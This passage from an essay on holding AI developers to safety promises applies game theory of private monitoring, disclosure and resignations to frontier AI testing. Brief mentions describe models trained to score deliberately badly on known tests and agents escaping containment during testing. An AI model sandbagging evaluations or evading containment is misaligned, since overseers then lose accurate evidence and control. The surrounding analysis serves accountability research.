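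When the institute described its approach in 2024, it said it would keep the details of its methods confidential, partly to stop developers from gaming the tests, and would publish only selected results, leaving out proprietary and security-sensitive information. It does not certify models as safe, and it leaves release decisions to the companies. An investor can therefore learn from it that a model is good at hacking, but will rarely learn whether the developer ignored a private warning.

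In September 2026, the institute's access came under threat. According to a Politico report cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026), the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The White House also wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

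Washington had withdrawn the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report cited by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). But the episode showed that Britain can spend eight times as much on testing and still lose early access because of a request from another government. The public may also learn less as a result, since British testers may publish something that American officials would rather keep quiet. If only the US government tests a model before release, its officials control all the official evidence.

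### What a government can do with what it knows

A government can do more with private evidence than METR can, because it can punish a developer without persuading anyone else to act. It can refuse to buy a product, open an investigation or restrict a sale. Like a bank supervisor acting on a confidential rating, it does not have to publish its reasons.

On June 12, 2026, the export-control bureau gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's filing says the bureau had never before used its export powers to control access to a model. The bureau first let an undisclosed group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls entirely on June 30. At about the same time, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government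 had vetted. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases.

These actions show that the US government can seriously harm an AI company very quickly. They are weak evidence that it punishes broken safety promises, because it can use the same powers against a company that has kept its promises but whose model worries officials, or against one that has annoyed them. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy alleges that the administration has retaliated against AI companies for refusing to allow certain uses of their technology. The group is suing the government and has an interest in putting the matter strongly,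 but other developers cannot easily judge whether the allegation is true because they do not know the rules.

In the earlier invented example, the threat of punishment was worth 22.5 and the gain from a breach was 10. If officials who want to protect the company shelve two out of every three cases, whether the evidence is right or wrong, the threat falls to 7.5 and no longer deters. Retaliation can weaken the threat even more. If keeping a promise means refusing something the government wants, and that refusal raises an honest developer's chance of punishment to 25%, the threat is worth only 0.9 × (0.30 − 0.25) × 100 = 4.5.

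Officials may shelve a case because they fear helping China, hurting share prices or losing a useful supplier. The 30-day review gives them another reason, because a government that examined a model and raised no objection will look careless if the model later causes harm. A 2009 executive order bars officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment, but they can leave a report unpublished without classifying it.

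### The case for secrecy, and a proposal for outside assessors

The national security case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system could show attackers how to do the same. A benchmark may use software flaws that the government knows about and others have not yet repaired. Developers could also train their models to do well, or deliberately badly, on questions they have seen. Delaying publication also gives defenders time to repair their systems, which was the stated purpose of testing in the US first.

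The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because an account of a successful hack, unlike crash data, can help someone repeat it. This risk is a reason to withhold methods and unrepaired flaws, but a much weaker reason to withhold the programme's rules or the names of participating companies. The UK institute's reports on named models suggest that a government can also publish some results without giving away its tests.

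Secrecy also prevents outsiders from catching the testers' technical mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and experience with classified work, and their contracts restrict outside business, so they do not depend on developers for money. The federation admits that another layer of review would take time and resources. It also wants the government's standards institute to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

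The assessors could catch a flawed benchmark or a mistaken result, which would reduce false alarms and missed dangers. But they would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The assessors also might not be free to publish what they found. The published criteria would help outsiders more directly, since a company the government had rejected as a partner could at least compare its own case with the rules.

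## Why coordinated sanctions break down when signals stay private

Customers, investors and employees, unlike a government, usually have to act together to hurt a large developer, and whoever acts first bears the losses. Each must therefore guess what the others know and will do. If evidence of a breach reaches several of them but confidentiality agreements stop them from telling each other, joint punishment can fail even though each has good evidence.

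### Two customers with confidential tests

The figures in this example are invented. Two large customers use the same developer's model, and each runs its own confidential test. Each test gives a bad result with probability 0.9 if the developer has broken its safety promise and 0.05 if it has not. The two tests' errors are independent.

If both customers cancel their contracts, the developer has to offer better terms to win them back, and each customer gains 1. A customer that cancels alone loses 2, because it gives up a useful product and changes nothing. A customer that does nothing gets 0.

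Take a customer that has just seen a bad result, and assume that the other customer will cancel if it has seen one too. Let *q* be the probability that it has. On average, cancelling then brings

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−2) = 3*q* − 2,

which is above zero only if *q* is above 2/3.

The value of *q* depends on how often the customers expect the developer to break its promise. Call that expected breach rate *r*. One customer sees a bad result with probability 0.9*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*), and both see one with probability 0.9²*r* + 0.05²(1 − *r*). Dividing the second expression by the first gives

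*q* = [0.81*r* + 0.0025(1 − *r*)] / [0.9*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*)].

At an expected breach rate of 10%, this is 0.08325/0.135, or about 0.62. Setting *q* equal to 2/3 and solving for *r* gives a threshold of about 13%.

| Expected breach rate | Chance of a breach, after one bad result | Chance that the other customer also saw a bad result | Average payoff from cancelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 0.05 | −1.85 |
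| 5% | 49% | 0.46 | −0.61 |
| 10% | 67% | 0.62 | −0.15 |
| 20% | 82% | 0.75 | +0.24 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.86 | +0.57 |

If the customers never expect a breach, a customer that sees a bad result will treat it as a false alarm. It will also expect the other customer to have seen nothing wrong, so it will do nothing. If they put the chance of a breach at 10%, a customer that sees a bad result will think the developer has probably broken its promise. It will still do nothing because it is not confident enough that the other customer knows.

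This makes the threat ineffective. In the earlier example, the developer gained 10 from a breach and lost 100 if punished, with δ at 0.9. If both customers always cancelled after a bad result, the threat would be worth 0.9 × (0.81 − 0.0025) × 100, or about 73, and the developer would comply. But once the customers were sure the developer would comply, neither would act on a bad result, and a developer that understood this could break its promise without being punished.

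A more accurate test does not solve the problem. If the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%, *q* falls to 0.01 for a customer that is sure the developer is complying, so that customer becomes even more confident that it is alone. Accuracy does help customers that have some doubts, since the threshold falls from 13% to about 3%.

Suppose that both customers see the result of a single test, and each knows that the other sees it. If the result is bad, each is certain that the other has seen a bad result, whatever either of them expects of the developer. Both can cancel even if they are convinced that the result is a false alarm, because each does better by cancelling as long as the other cancels too. The threat is worth 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.05) × 100 = 76.5, which is hardly more than 73, but the customers now have reason to carry it out. However, they punish an honest developer in 5% of periods,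 whereas two independent bad results would coincide in only 0.25%. A public signal also doesn't guarantee joint action, because if each customer expects the other to ignore the result, both will ignore it.

The example covers a single round, but players can do better when the game repeats. Sugaya (2011), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved that players who are patient enough can generally sustain cooperation without talking, if each can receive enough different signals.

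### Why a lone observer blames bad luck

Economists first worked out how firms can base joint punishment on a public signal. In a cartel model that Edward Green and Robert Porter published in 1984, firms cannot see how much their rivals produce, but they all see the market price. When the price falls far enough, they all start punishing, even though every firm has kept to the agreement and an unlucky shock caused the fall. They have to punish because cheating would otherwise be profitable, and they can do it together because they have all seen the same price.

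In 1964 George Stigler had described a harder case, in which firms cut prices secretly and each sees only its own sales. A firm that loses sales cannot tell whether a rival has undercut it or demand has weakened, and it does not know what the other firms have seen. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the difficulty of such games to this lack of common information. Kandori later described the question of whether cooperation survives in general under private monitoring as among the "best known long-standing open questions in economic theory" (quoted by Sugaya).

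The simplest threat is to stop cooperating for good once someone cheats. Jehiel and Samuelson (2021), in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation*, point out that no version of this threat works under private monitoring, where each player sees only their own signals of what the other did, however precise those signals are. A player who is sure that the other has cooperated will blame a bad signal on noise and not punish it, so the other player can cheat without being punished.

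*Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and van Damme, 1997) shows the reasoning in a small model of trade. Two traders exchange fruit for two seasons, one sending lychees and the other mangoes. Each can send good fruit, send cheap fruit, or stay out of the trade. Good fruit occasionally spoils on the way. Nobody has a reason to send good fruit in the last season, so the best they can achieve is good fruit in the first season and cheap fruit in the second. To deter each other from sending cheap fruit in the first season, they threaten not to trade in the second if bad fruit arrives.

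If both traders can see both deliveries, the threat works. They sometimes stop trading because a delivery spoiled even though neither cheated, but the loss from this disappears as spoilage becomes rare.

The threat to stop trading fails if each trader sees only the fruit that reaches them. Suppose a trader sent good lychees and received rotten mangoes. She was certain that her partner would send good mangoes, so she concludes that they spoiled on the way. Her own lychees almost certainly arrived in good condition, so her partner will be happy to trade again. Refusing would only lose her a profitable second season, so she keeps trading. Her partner can foresee this and has no reason to send good mangoes in the first place. The argument holds for any fixed number of seasons, and Bhaskar and van Damme think it applies quite generally when signals are independent and players do not randomise.

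Hitoshi Matsushima had published a broader negative result in 1991, which he called an anti-folk theorem. A folk theorem is a proof that patient players can sustain cooperation through repetition. Matsushima assumed that signals are independent and that players ignore information that does not change what they expect the others to do. Under those conditions, players who do not randomise can only repeat what they would do in a single round. The second assumption rules out punishment, because a player who is sure the others have complied learns nothing about what they will do next from a bad signal.

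The problem can arise even when a sanctioner needs no allies. Bhaskar and van Damme also study a customer who buys repeatedly from one seller. If the seller always supplies good quality, a defective item can only be bad luck, so the customer should keep buying, which makes the threat to leave empty. A company that relies on an AI model and is satisfied with the developer is in much the same position when one of its own tests gives a bad result.

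Punishment is rational only if there is some real chance of cheating. Bhaskar and van Damme summarize this as "cooperation requires defection". In one equilibrium of their two-season model, each trader secretly chooses at random between an honest plan and a cheating plan. An honest trader sends good fruit and stops trading if bad fruit arrives. As spoilage becomes rare, the probability of honesty approaches the saving from sending cheap fruit divided by the loss from missing the second season. If the saving is half the loss, each trader is honest about half the time.

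A heavier punishment makes honesty rarer in this equilibrium. Each trader must be indifferent between the two plans, and when more is at stake in the second season, fewer honest partners are needed to make honesty worthwhile. Unless the signals are strongly correlated, no equilibrium of the two-season game comes close to the full benefit of honest trade, even when the signals are almost perfect. A random event that both traders can see would largely fix this.

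Patience does not make permanent punishments work either, even though a more patient developer had more to fear in the simple formula for deterrence. Compte (2002), in *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Players in his model never return to cooperation once they have started to cheat. If they are patient enough and see only private signals, they end up with almost no more than if they had cheated each other from the start. The result does not rule out deterrence by sanctioners that forgive, but it suggests that customers should not count on a permanent boycott to deter a developer.

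### Knowing what others know

An event is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) argues that perfect coordination requires common knowledge. Two people who watch an announcement together have common knowledge of it, but they may not if they read about it separately, even if both know all the facts.

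In 1989, Ariel Rubinstein used his electronic mail game to show how much can depend on this difference. The game can be adapted to the two customers. Breaches are rare, and acting together benefits the customers only after a breach. The first customer always learns whether a breach has occurred. If one has, her computer automatically sends a message to the second customer's computer, which automatically confirms receipt. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 5% chance of getting lost. Each customer then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and decides whether to act, with the same payoffs as before.

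If the second customer has received nothing, there has probably been no breach, so he does nothing. If the first customer's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation, either her message got lost (probability 0.05) or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475). The chance that her message never arrived is therefore about 51%. In that case the second customer will do nothing, so the chance that he acts is at most 49%. She acts only if that chance is more than 67%, so she does nothing too.

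The second customer can repeat this reasoning if he has received one message but no reply to his confirmation. There is a 51% chance that his confirmation got lost, and he has worked out that the first customer does nothing in that case, so he does nothing either. The same argument applies after any number of messages. After ten, both customers know about the breach, each knows that the other knows, and so on for several layers, but neither acts. Reducing the chance of a lost message does not help. If that chance is ε, the customer whose message has gone unanswered puts the probability that it never arrived at 1/(2 − ε), which is always more than one half.

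Most people would probably act after a few confirmations. The players in Rubinstein's model may be too sure that everyone is rational, and without that certainty they may be able to act. But his conclusion holds under several other changes to the model. *Faulty Communication* (Morris 2000) extends it to more realistic timing and to groups of more than two people who meet publicly but never all at once. Employees who discuss a breach only in separate team meetings might have the same difficulty coordinating.

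How the news travels matters as much as how many times people confirm it. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* replaces the chain of confirmations with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. Suppose the mediator sends each customer one message, which again has a 5% chance of getting lost. A customer that receives its message believes with probability 0.95 that the other has received one too. That is well above 2/3, so they can now act together even though neither has confirmed anything.

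Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, introduced a way to measure how close a group is to common knowledge, replacing knowledge with belief of at least a given probability *p*. An event is common *p*-belief between two people if both believe it with probability at least *p*, both believe with probability at least *p* that both believe it, and so on. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, sets out a simpler test that doesn't require checking every level of belief. An event is *p*-evident if, whenever it occurs, both people believe with probability at least *p* that it has occurred. A *p*-evident event is common *p*-belief whenever it occurs.

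In the example with two tests, joint action depends on both customers having seen a bad result. When both have, each believes this with probability *q*. At an expected breach rate of 20%, the event is common 0.75-belief, which is enough to support joint action. At 10%, it is only common 0.62-belief, below the 2/3 that each customer needs. In the e-mail game, no number of confirmations produces common *p*-belief in the breach for any *p* above one half, because whoever sent the last message always thinks it probably failed to arrive.

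More information can make coordination harder, as Morris shows with an abstract example. Two people with no information about a likely event may both assign it a probability of 99%, and each knows that the other does. The event is then common 0.99-belief. If each of them then receives different, partly overlapping information, the event may no longer be common *p*-belief for any *p* of one half or more. A regulator that briefs two companies separately might leave both better informed about a developer but less able to predict what the other will do.

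### When everyone sees almost the same thing

In what theorists call almost-public monitoring, each player sees a private copy of a signal, and the copies nearly always match. For example, two investors who read different summaries of a confidential report will usually, but not always, come away with the same impression.

Mailath and Morris found in *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (1999) that a joint punishment that works with a public signal can fail if there is even a tiny chance that players see different signals. In *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (2005), they traced the problem to punishments that depend on events long past, such as a grim trigger, under which players cooperate until the first bad signal and then punish forever.

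Suppose an investor sees a bad summary in January and sells its shares, but sees only good summaries for the rest of the year. Good summaries may be more likely if the other investors still hold their shares, because a developer whose investors have all sold has little reason to behave well. Each good summary can therefore make the investor more confident that the others never saw the bad one and that it is the only one punishing the developer. The investor then no longer wants to keep doing so.

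Players can avoid this by basing their behaviour only on a fixed number of recent signals. Suppose two investors' copies of each report match 99% of the time. The probability that they agree on all of the last three reports is 97%, but for the last hundred it is only 37%. Mailath and Morris show that when private signals are rich enough, such short-memory rules are essentially the only ones that can coordinate what players do next. It is unclear how much cooperation players lose by ignoring older signals, though the loss is severe in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Sanctioners that all receive similar confidential reports would find it easier to coordinate a three-month suspension of purchases after a bad report than a permanent boycott.

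### How closely AI developers fit the theory

The false-alarm argument is strongest when everyone is sure that a developer keeps its promises. Given the industry's uneven record, few people who follow AI companies have much reason to be that sure. Jehiel and Samuelson question the usual way of modelling expectations and let players form them from a rough record of what people did in similar games. An investor who looked at developers' records might well expect a breach rate above 13%, and could then take a private warning seriously. A company with an excellent record would be harder to punish on private evidence, because sanctioners may be most likely to dismiss its first breach as a false alarm.

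Signals about AI developers are also unlikely to be independent. METR and Redwood Research read the same OpenAI transcripts, and the American and British institutes have tested models together. In either case, a faulty test that gives one group a false alarm will probably give the other one too. Bhaskar and van Damme show that correlated signals can make punishment rational. If bad weather tends to spoil both shipments, a trader who receives bad fruit has reason to think that her partner has too and will also stop trading.

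In the example with two customers, a correlation of about 0.65 between their false alarms is enough for each to act on a bad result even if neither ever expects a breach. But the customers would punish an honest developer more often, in about 3.3% of periods instead of 0.25%. They would also have to know that their signals were correlated. If two customers unknowingly hired the same testing firm, their evidence would match, but neither would have reason to expect that. Employees are better placed to know what others have seen. If the Anthropic staff who receive its full risk reports know who else has read them, they may be close to having a public signal within their group.

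Many sanctioners, including most customers and investors, receive no private signal at all. Suppose the second customer in the example has only a 50% chance of having tested the model. Even if the first customer is certain of a breach, the chance that the second has seen a bad result is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which is too low to justify acting. Unless the second customer has at least a 74% chance of having tested the model, it is not worthwhile for the first to act, however strongly it suspects a breach.

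Large groups face a similar problem. Suppose five customers must all act, and each has run an independent test. A customer that is certain of a breach puts the chance that the other four all saw bad results at 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just short of the two-thirds it needs. A sanction that needs only some of them to join would be easier to organise.

Some sanctions, such as a subpoena, an export restriction or a higher insurance premium, do not require coordination. Whoever imposes one still has to decide whether a bad signal is a false alarm, but does not have to guess whether others have seen it. A regulator can also respond to a weak signal by investigating. An investigation does much less harm than a boycott if the signal turns out to be wrong, and it may produce evidence strong enough to justify a penalty.

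For observers who need allies, much depends on how much they would lose by acting alone. If an observer gains 1 from joint action and loses *c* by acting alone, they act only if *q* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). Cutting the loss from 2 to 0.5 lowers this threshold from 2/3 to 1/3, and the expected breach rate at which customers will act falls from 13% to just under 3%. If the loss is 9 or more, no expected breach rate is high enough, because even a certain breach gives the other observer a bad signal only 90% of the time. An employee who would lose a job, valuable shares and the chance of working elsewhere in the industry could easily be in that position.

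## What informed parties can enforce without speaking

Game theorists have found strategies that let players punish a breach without having to guess what the others saw, but the players must be very patient and behave precisely. An informed party that can hurt a developer on its own does not need these strategies. Outsiders can also learn something when informed parties resign, or when an expected report does not appear.

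### Punishing without knowing what others saw

In 2002, Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki published a belief-free equilibrium solution to the repeated prisoner's dilemma with private signals. Yamamoto (2012) explains in *Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence* that a player's best reply in such an equilibrium never depends on the past, so the player can ignore what the other may have seen.

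Suppose two rival developers have promised each other to run an expensive safeguard (the figures here are invented). A developer that drops it gains 10 in that period and its rival loses 20, so if both drop it, each is 10 worse off overall. Each developer privately sees a signal of the other's conduct. The signal is bad with probability 0.9 if the other dropped the safeguard and 0.05 if it did not. The discount factor δ is 0.9.

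Each developer follows a rule with two modes. In generous mode it runs the safeguard, and after a bad signal it switches to harsh mode with 16% probability. In harsh mode it drops the safeguard, and after a good signal it switches back with the same probability. Over the long run, a developer's payoff is about 82 higher if its rival starts in generous mode than in harsh mode.

A developer that drops the safeguard gains 10 today. If its rival is in generous mode, the breach makes a bad signal more likely, which makes the rival more likely to turn harsh. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.16 × 82, or about 10. If the rival is already in harsh mode, the breach makes it less likely to turn generous again, and the expected loss is also about 10. The loss cancels the gain in both cases, so the developer does equally well whether it runs the safeguard or drops it.

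It therefore doesn't matter what the rival has seen. A developer that gets a bad signal loses nothing by punishing the rival, even if it is sure the signal is a false alarm. If both start in generous mode, each loses about 0.6 per period on average to false alarms, far less than the 10 it would lose if neither kept its promise.

Greater patience does not reduce this loss. Ely and Välimäki avoided most of it by assuming almost perfect signals. Later theorists let players collect many signals before judging each other. In the strategies Yamamoto studies, players stick to one action throughout a long review phase. Over 20 periods, a rival produces on average one bad signal if it runs the safeguard and 18 if it drops it, so a developer can tell the two cases apart almost perfectly.

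The rule must be tuned precisely to what a developer gains by dropping the safeguard. If the gain is 11 instead of 10, both developers will always drop the safeguard. If it is 9, neither will want to drop it even to punish the other, so the threat disappears. If the developers are too impatient (δ below about 0.59), neither can deter its rival even by turning harsh after every bad signal.

### Extending the idea to larger groups

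Yamamoto points out that simple generous and harsh modes work poorly with more than two players, because those who want to punish one player must coordinate. Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski dealt with this problem in the case of nearly perfect monitoring by having players use some of their actions as messages. Yamamoto allows much noisier signals, so two players may read the same message differently. His players therefore use more rounds of actions to agree on what an earlier message meant.

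Sugaya gave the general proof, which holds for almost any pattern of signals. His players also divide the game into long phases. They begin each phase by communicating their modes and end it by reporting what they saw, again using only their actions. He arranges the players in a ring, and each decides how generously to treat the next, so any player can start a punishment alone.

Each player must be able to receive many different signals. Sugaya's stated condition requires at least twice as many signals per player as the total number of actions available to all players. With a developer and five customers who have two options each, every player needs at least 24 possible signals, whereas a pass-or-fail test has two. He admits that the condition is stricter than his proof needs. He also proves only that some level of patience is enough, and that level may be very high.

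Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, studied players who see almost the same signals and remember only recent ones. They found that patient players lose little by forgetting older signals if the signals are rich enough and everyone can see some random event, such as a public lottery draw. But the memory these players need grows without limit as they become more patient, and some must again be indifferent between several actions.

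These results show that joint punishment is still possible in principle under a confidentiality agreement. They are much less useful as a plan for AI customers, who would need to agree on a code in advance, follow it for years and punish exactly as often as the theory requires. Few of them can be confident that the market will look the same in three years. A court might also find that a customer breached its NDA by using a purchase order as a coded message.

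### Sanctions that one party can impose

A government can refuse a contract, an evaluator can withdraw and an employee can resign without waiting for anyone else. If a sanctioner acts on every bad signal, and its signals are as accurate as the rival developers' were, a breach raises the chance of punishment from 0.05 to 0.9, an increase of 0.85. If the breach is worth 10 to the developer, a sanction that takes effect at once deters it only if the developer loses more than 10/0.85, or about 11.8, when sanctioned. If the sanction takes effect one period later and δ is 0.9, the loss has to be more than about 13.1.

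A developer could easily lose that much if a large government contract ended, but rarely if one employee left. Small sanctions can still add up. Suppose five customers each run an independent test, and the developer loses 3 for each customer that leaves. A breach then raises its expected loss by 5 × 0.85 × 3 = 12.75, which is enough. Each customer leaves for its own reasons, such as fear that the model will damage its business, so this is not a boycott.

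A lone sanctioner that trusts the developer may still dismiss a bad signal as a false alarm, but it can avoid this by committing in advance. For example, a customer could sign a contract that ends automatically if the model fails a specified test, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether to believe the result. An honest developer would then lose the contract in 5% of periods, and would presumably charge more to cover that risk.

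An evaluator's threat to withdraw is weaker. A developer that wants less scrutiny may be glad to see the evaluator go, and the evaluator loses the access that let it notice breaches. The developer suffers mainly if customers and regulators notice the departure and ask why. An evaluator could make this more likely by announcing when it starts work and securing the right to announce when it stops.

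### How punishment spreads without explanation

People can also pass on a punishment without explaining it. In 1992, Michihiro Kandori studied a community whose members meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each member sees only their own meetings, so they cannot tell who else has cheated. Each member cooperates until someone cheats them, then cheats everyone they meet.

In a community of 100, one person who cheats leads a second to start cheating, those two lead about two more to do so, and so on. On average, about half the community is cheating after six rounds and nearly everyone after nine. A player who can foresee this collapse has a reason not to cheat first.

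The threat fails if a player who has been cheated would rather keep cooperating to slow the collapse of cooperation. Kandori ruled this out by setting a large enough loss for cooperating with a cheat. A single mistake could also end cooperation across the whole community for good. In 1994, Glenn Ellison showed that a milder punishment can work for any prisoner's dilemma. His players use a random public event to decide when to start cooperating again, and occasional mistakes lower their payoffs only slightly.

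A developer's staff are probably the closest parallel to Kandori's players. If an engineer refuses a task or leaves, colleagues notice the effect on their own work and may do the same, without anyone revealing a secret. But a colleague's departure can have many causes, whereas Kandori's players know when someone has cheated them.

### What a resignation tells outsiders

AI staff resigned publicly for very different reasons in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". CNN (2026) noted that he referred to Anthropic only vaguely and did not say why he was leaving. He wrote of "a whole series of interconnected crises" and planned to work on poetry, according to The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic*. Anthropic said he had not been in charge of its broader safeguards.

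In the same week, a researcher left OpenAI over its plans for advertising, and two co-founders left Elon Musk's company xAI without a clear explanation. Musk said that a reorganisation had required "parting ways with some people", so outsiders could not be sure whether the co-founders had chosen to leave. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary, summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some feared losing control of AI, some objected to military work, and others thought they could study unemployment better from outside.

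A resignation may reveal little about whether a breach has occurred. Suppose outsiders put the chance of a serious breach at 20%, and a safety researcher leaves in a given year with probability 15% if there has been no breach and 30% if there has. One resignation raises the estimated chance of a breach to 33%. Three independent resignations, considered alone, raise it to 67%. But if the three belonged to a team of ten and the other seven stayed, the estimate is only 34%, because people who know of a breach are less likely to stay.

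A resignation is more informative when the person gives up a lot and explains why they left. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May and resigned that September. The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) reported that he had joined Anthropic in search of a more cautious approach and was leaving the industry. He therefore probably did not leave for a better offer from a rival. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported some of what he said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

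In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) considered Coxon sincere but thought that working at the leading companies distorts employees' forecasts. Resigning at a personal sacrifice can show that someone believes what they say, but they may still be wrong. Coxon had also worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, so he may have known less than a safety manager about whether Anthropic was following its framework.

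Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post gained more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a nearly identical post by Jan Leike when he left OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million for Sharma's in its first two days. Lambert attributes the difference largely to timing, because the Hugging Face breach and new mathematical results had already made the public more receptive. Coxon had also arranged a story with the Wall Street Journal beforehand. The size of his audience is therefore a poor measure of the strength of his evidence.

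A post that so many people see is almost a public signal, which should make joint action easier, but it also has to give sanctioners a reason to act. The journalist Ian Krietzberg told Fortune (2026) that Coxon was "not revealing non-public information" and had not described any specific wrongdoing. A prosecutor or customer could not have told from the post whether Anthropic had broken a promise, or which one. Confidentiality may encourage this vagueness, because employees can usually share general fears more safely than the contents of an incident log.

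David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, was somewhat more specific when he resigned in October. He said the company was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary as it hurried from one launch to the next (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). His job gives that criticism some weight, but his main example, OpenAI's failure to contain its agents during testing, was already public. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its testing systems and working more with outside testers.

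### Drawing conclusions from silence

Outsiders can learn from a missing report if they know somebody could have published it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained the logic in 1981. Suppose developers receive safety scores from 1 to 5, which they can publish or withhold but cannot fake. A developer with a 5 publishes it. Customers then know that a silent developer scored 4 at most, so a developer with a 4 publishes to avoid being mistaken for a worse one. The same reasoning leads developers with a 3, and then those with a 2, to publish, until only developers with a 1 stay silent. Economists call this unravelling.

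It depends on everyone knowing that the developer has a score and is free to publish it. In 1985, Ronald Dye showed that companies can hide bad news if investors think they may simply have no news. A confidentiality rule can provide the same cover. Suppose that 20% of an evaluator's findings are bad and never appear, while good findings appear unless a rule blocks them for an unrelated reason. If the rule blocks a share *s* of good findings, the chance that silence hides a bad one is

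0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*s*).

| Share of good findings that the rule blocks | Share of all findings that never appear | Chance that a missing finding is bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 30% | 44% | 45% |
| 90% | 92% | 22% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% |

Without such a rule, outsiders can conclude that a silent developer has a bad finding. If the rule blocks 30% of good findings, a silent developer is still more than twice as likely as average to have a bad one. If it blocks 90%, outsiders learn almost nothing from silence, and if it blocks 100%, they learn nothing, because the chance of a bad finding stays at the 20% they started with.

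Before the reported ban on CAISI's capability reports, a missing report might have made a customer suspicious of a particular developer. With all the reports banned, customers can't infer anything about a developer from a missing one. A ban therefore protects developers with bad results and keeps careful developers from standing out, unless they can prove their good results in some other way.

A narrow list of reasons for redaction, like the one the AI Evaluator Forum has proposed, would keep *s* low. Announcing the publication date in advance would also help, because if a report were missing, many people would notice on the same day and know that others had noticed too. They could then respond together without anyone disclosing the finding.

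Developers largely choose how much secrecy to ask for, so outsiders can also draw conclusions from that choice. A developer that refuses to let evaluators work without restrictions may have something to hide, but a careful company may also refuse because it wants to protect a training method, which gives a careless one an excuse to do the same. Suspicion is fairer when other developers have accepted the same terms without obvious harm.

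### Two systems that punish on confidential ratings

Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from the layers of backup and careful planning at nuclear power plants. The nuclear industry also has long experience of acting on confidential evidence. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 (best) to 5.

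The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does not publish its ratings of nuclear plants. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how its president showed them to the assembled chief executives at an annual meeting, utility by utility. Each executive knew that the others had seen the ratings too, so they were a public signal within the room. A chief executive with a poor rating had to face peers who knew that an accident at one plant could turn the public against every utility there. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs a utility money even though the public never learns of it.

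Embarrassment and higher premiums do not always work. INPO pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing letter about its management, and its top executives soon left. INPO's private criticism had much more effect once the regulator had closed the plant.

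American bank supervisors also rate banks from 1 to 5 on matters such as capital, management and the ability to meet withdrawals. Banks may not publish their ratings. A poor rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums and stop it from buying other banks, and supervisors can go on to issue formal orders or remove managers, all without any action by customers. One argument for secrecy is that news of a bad rating could start a run on a bank that would otherwise have recovered.

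Secrecy can also hide a supervisor's hesitation. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not acted forcefully enough. Depositors did not know about the warnings, so they could not have pressed supervisors to act sooner.

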